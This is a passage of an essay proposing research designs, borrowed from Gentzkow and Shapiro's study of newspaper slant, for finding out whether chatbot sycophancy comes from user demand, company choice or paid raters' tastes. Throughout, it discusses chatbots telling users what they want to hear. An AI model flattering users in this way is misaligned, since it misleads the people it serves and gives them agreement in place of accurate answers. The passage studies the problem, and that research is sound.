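The influence could have run the other way, with newspapers shaping their readers' politics. To check, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from church attendance, which a local newspaper is unlikely to affect, and got a similar result. A chatbot study could address the same problem by measuring how much people like being agreed with before they start using the product.

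Researchers could estimate the level of sycophancy that keeps the most users, which is what demand alone would produce, and compare it with the chatbot's current level. If the current level is well above the estimate, user demand can't be the whole explanation. If the two match, demand is a plausible cause, though the company could have arrived at that level by accident.

The comparison across markets is harder to copy because a few chatbots serve people all over the world, whereas hundreds of newspapers served separate local audiences. Apps that different businesses build on the same model might vary enough, if researchers asked each one the same questions. Such a comparison would explain why some apps are more sycophantic than others, but not why all of them are sycophantic.

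Newspaper reporters pose the same difficulty as paid raters. Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that if local reporters always shared local readers' politics, a newspaper that followed its reporters would look the same as one that followed its readers. They argue that readers mattered more, because newspapers can hire nationally and would lose about 18% of their circulation by moving one standard deviation from the most profitable slant. Chatbot companies can also choose their raters. Researchers could learn the most from products whose raters and users have different tastes, perhaps because they live in different countries.
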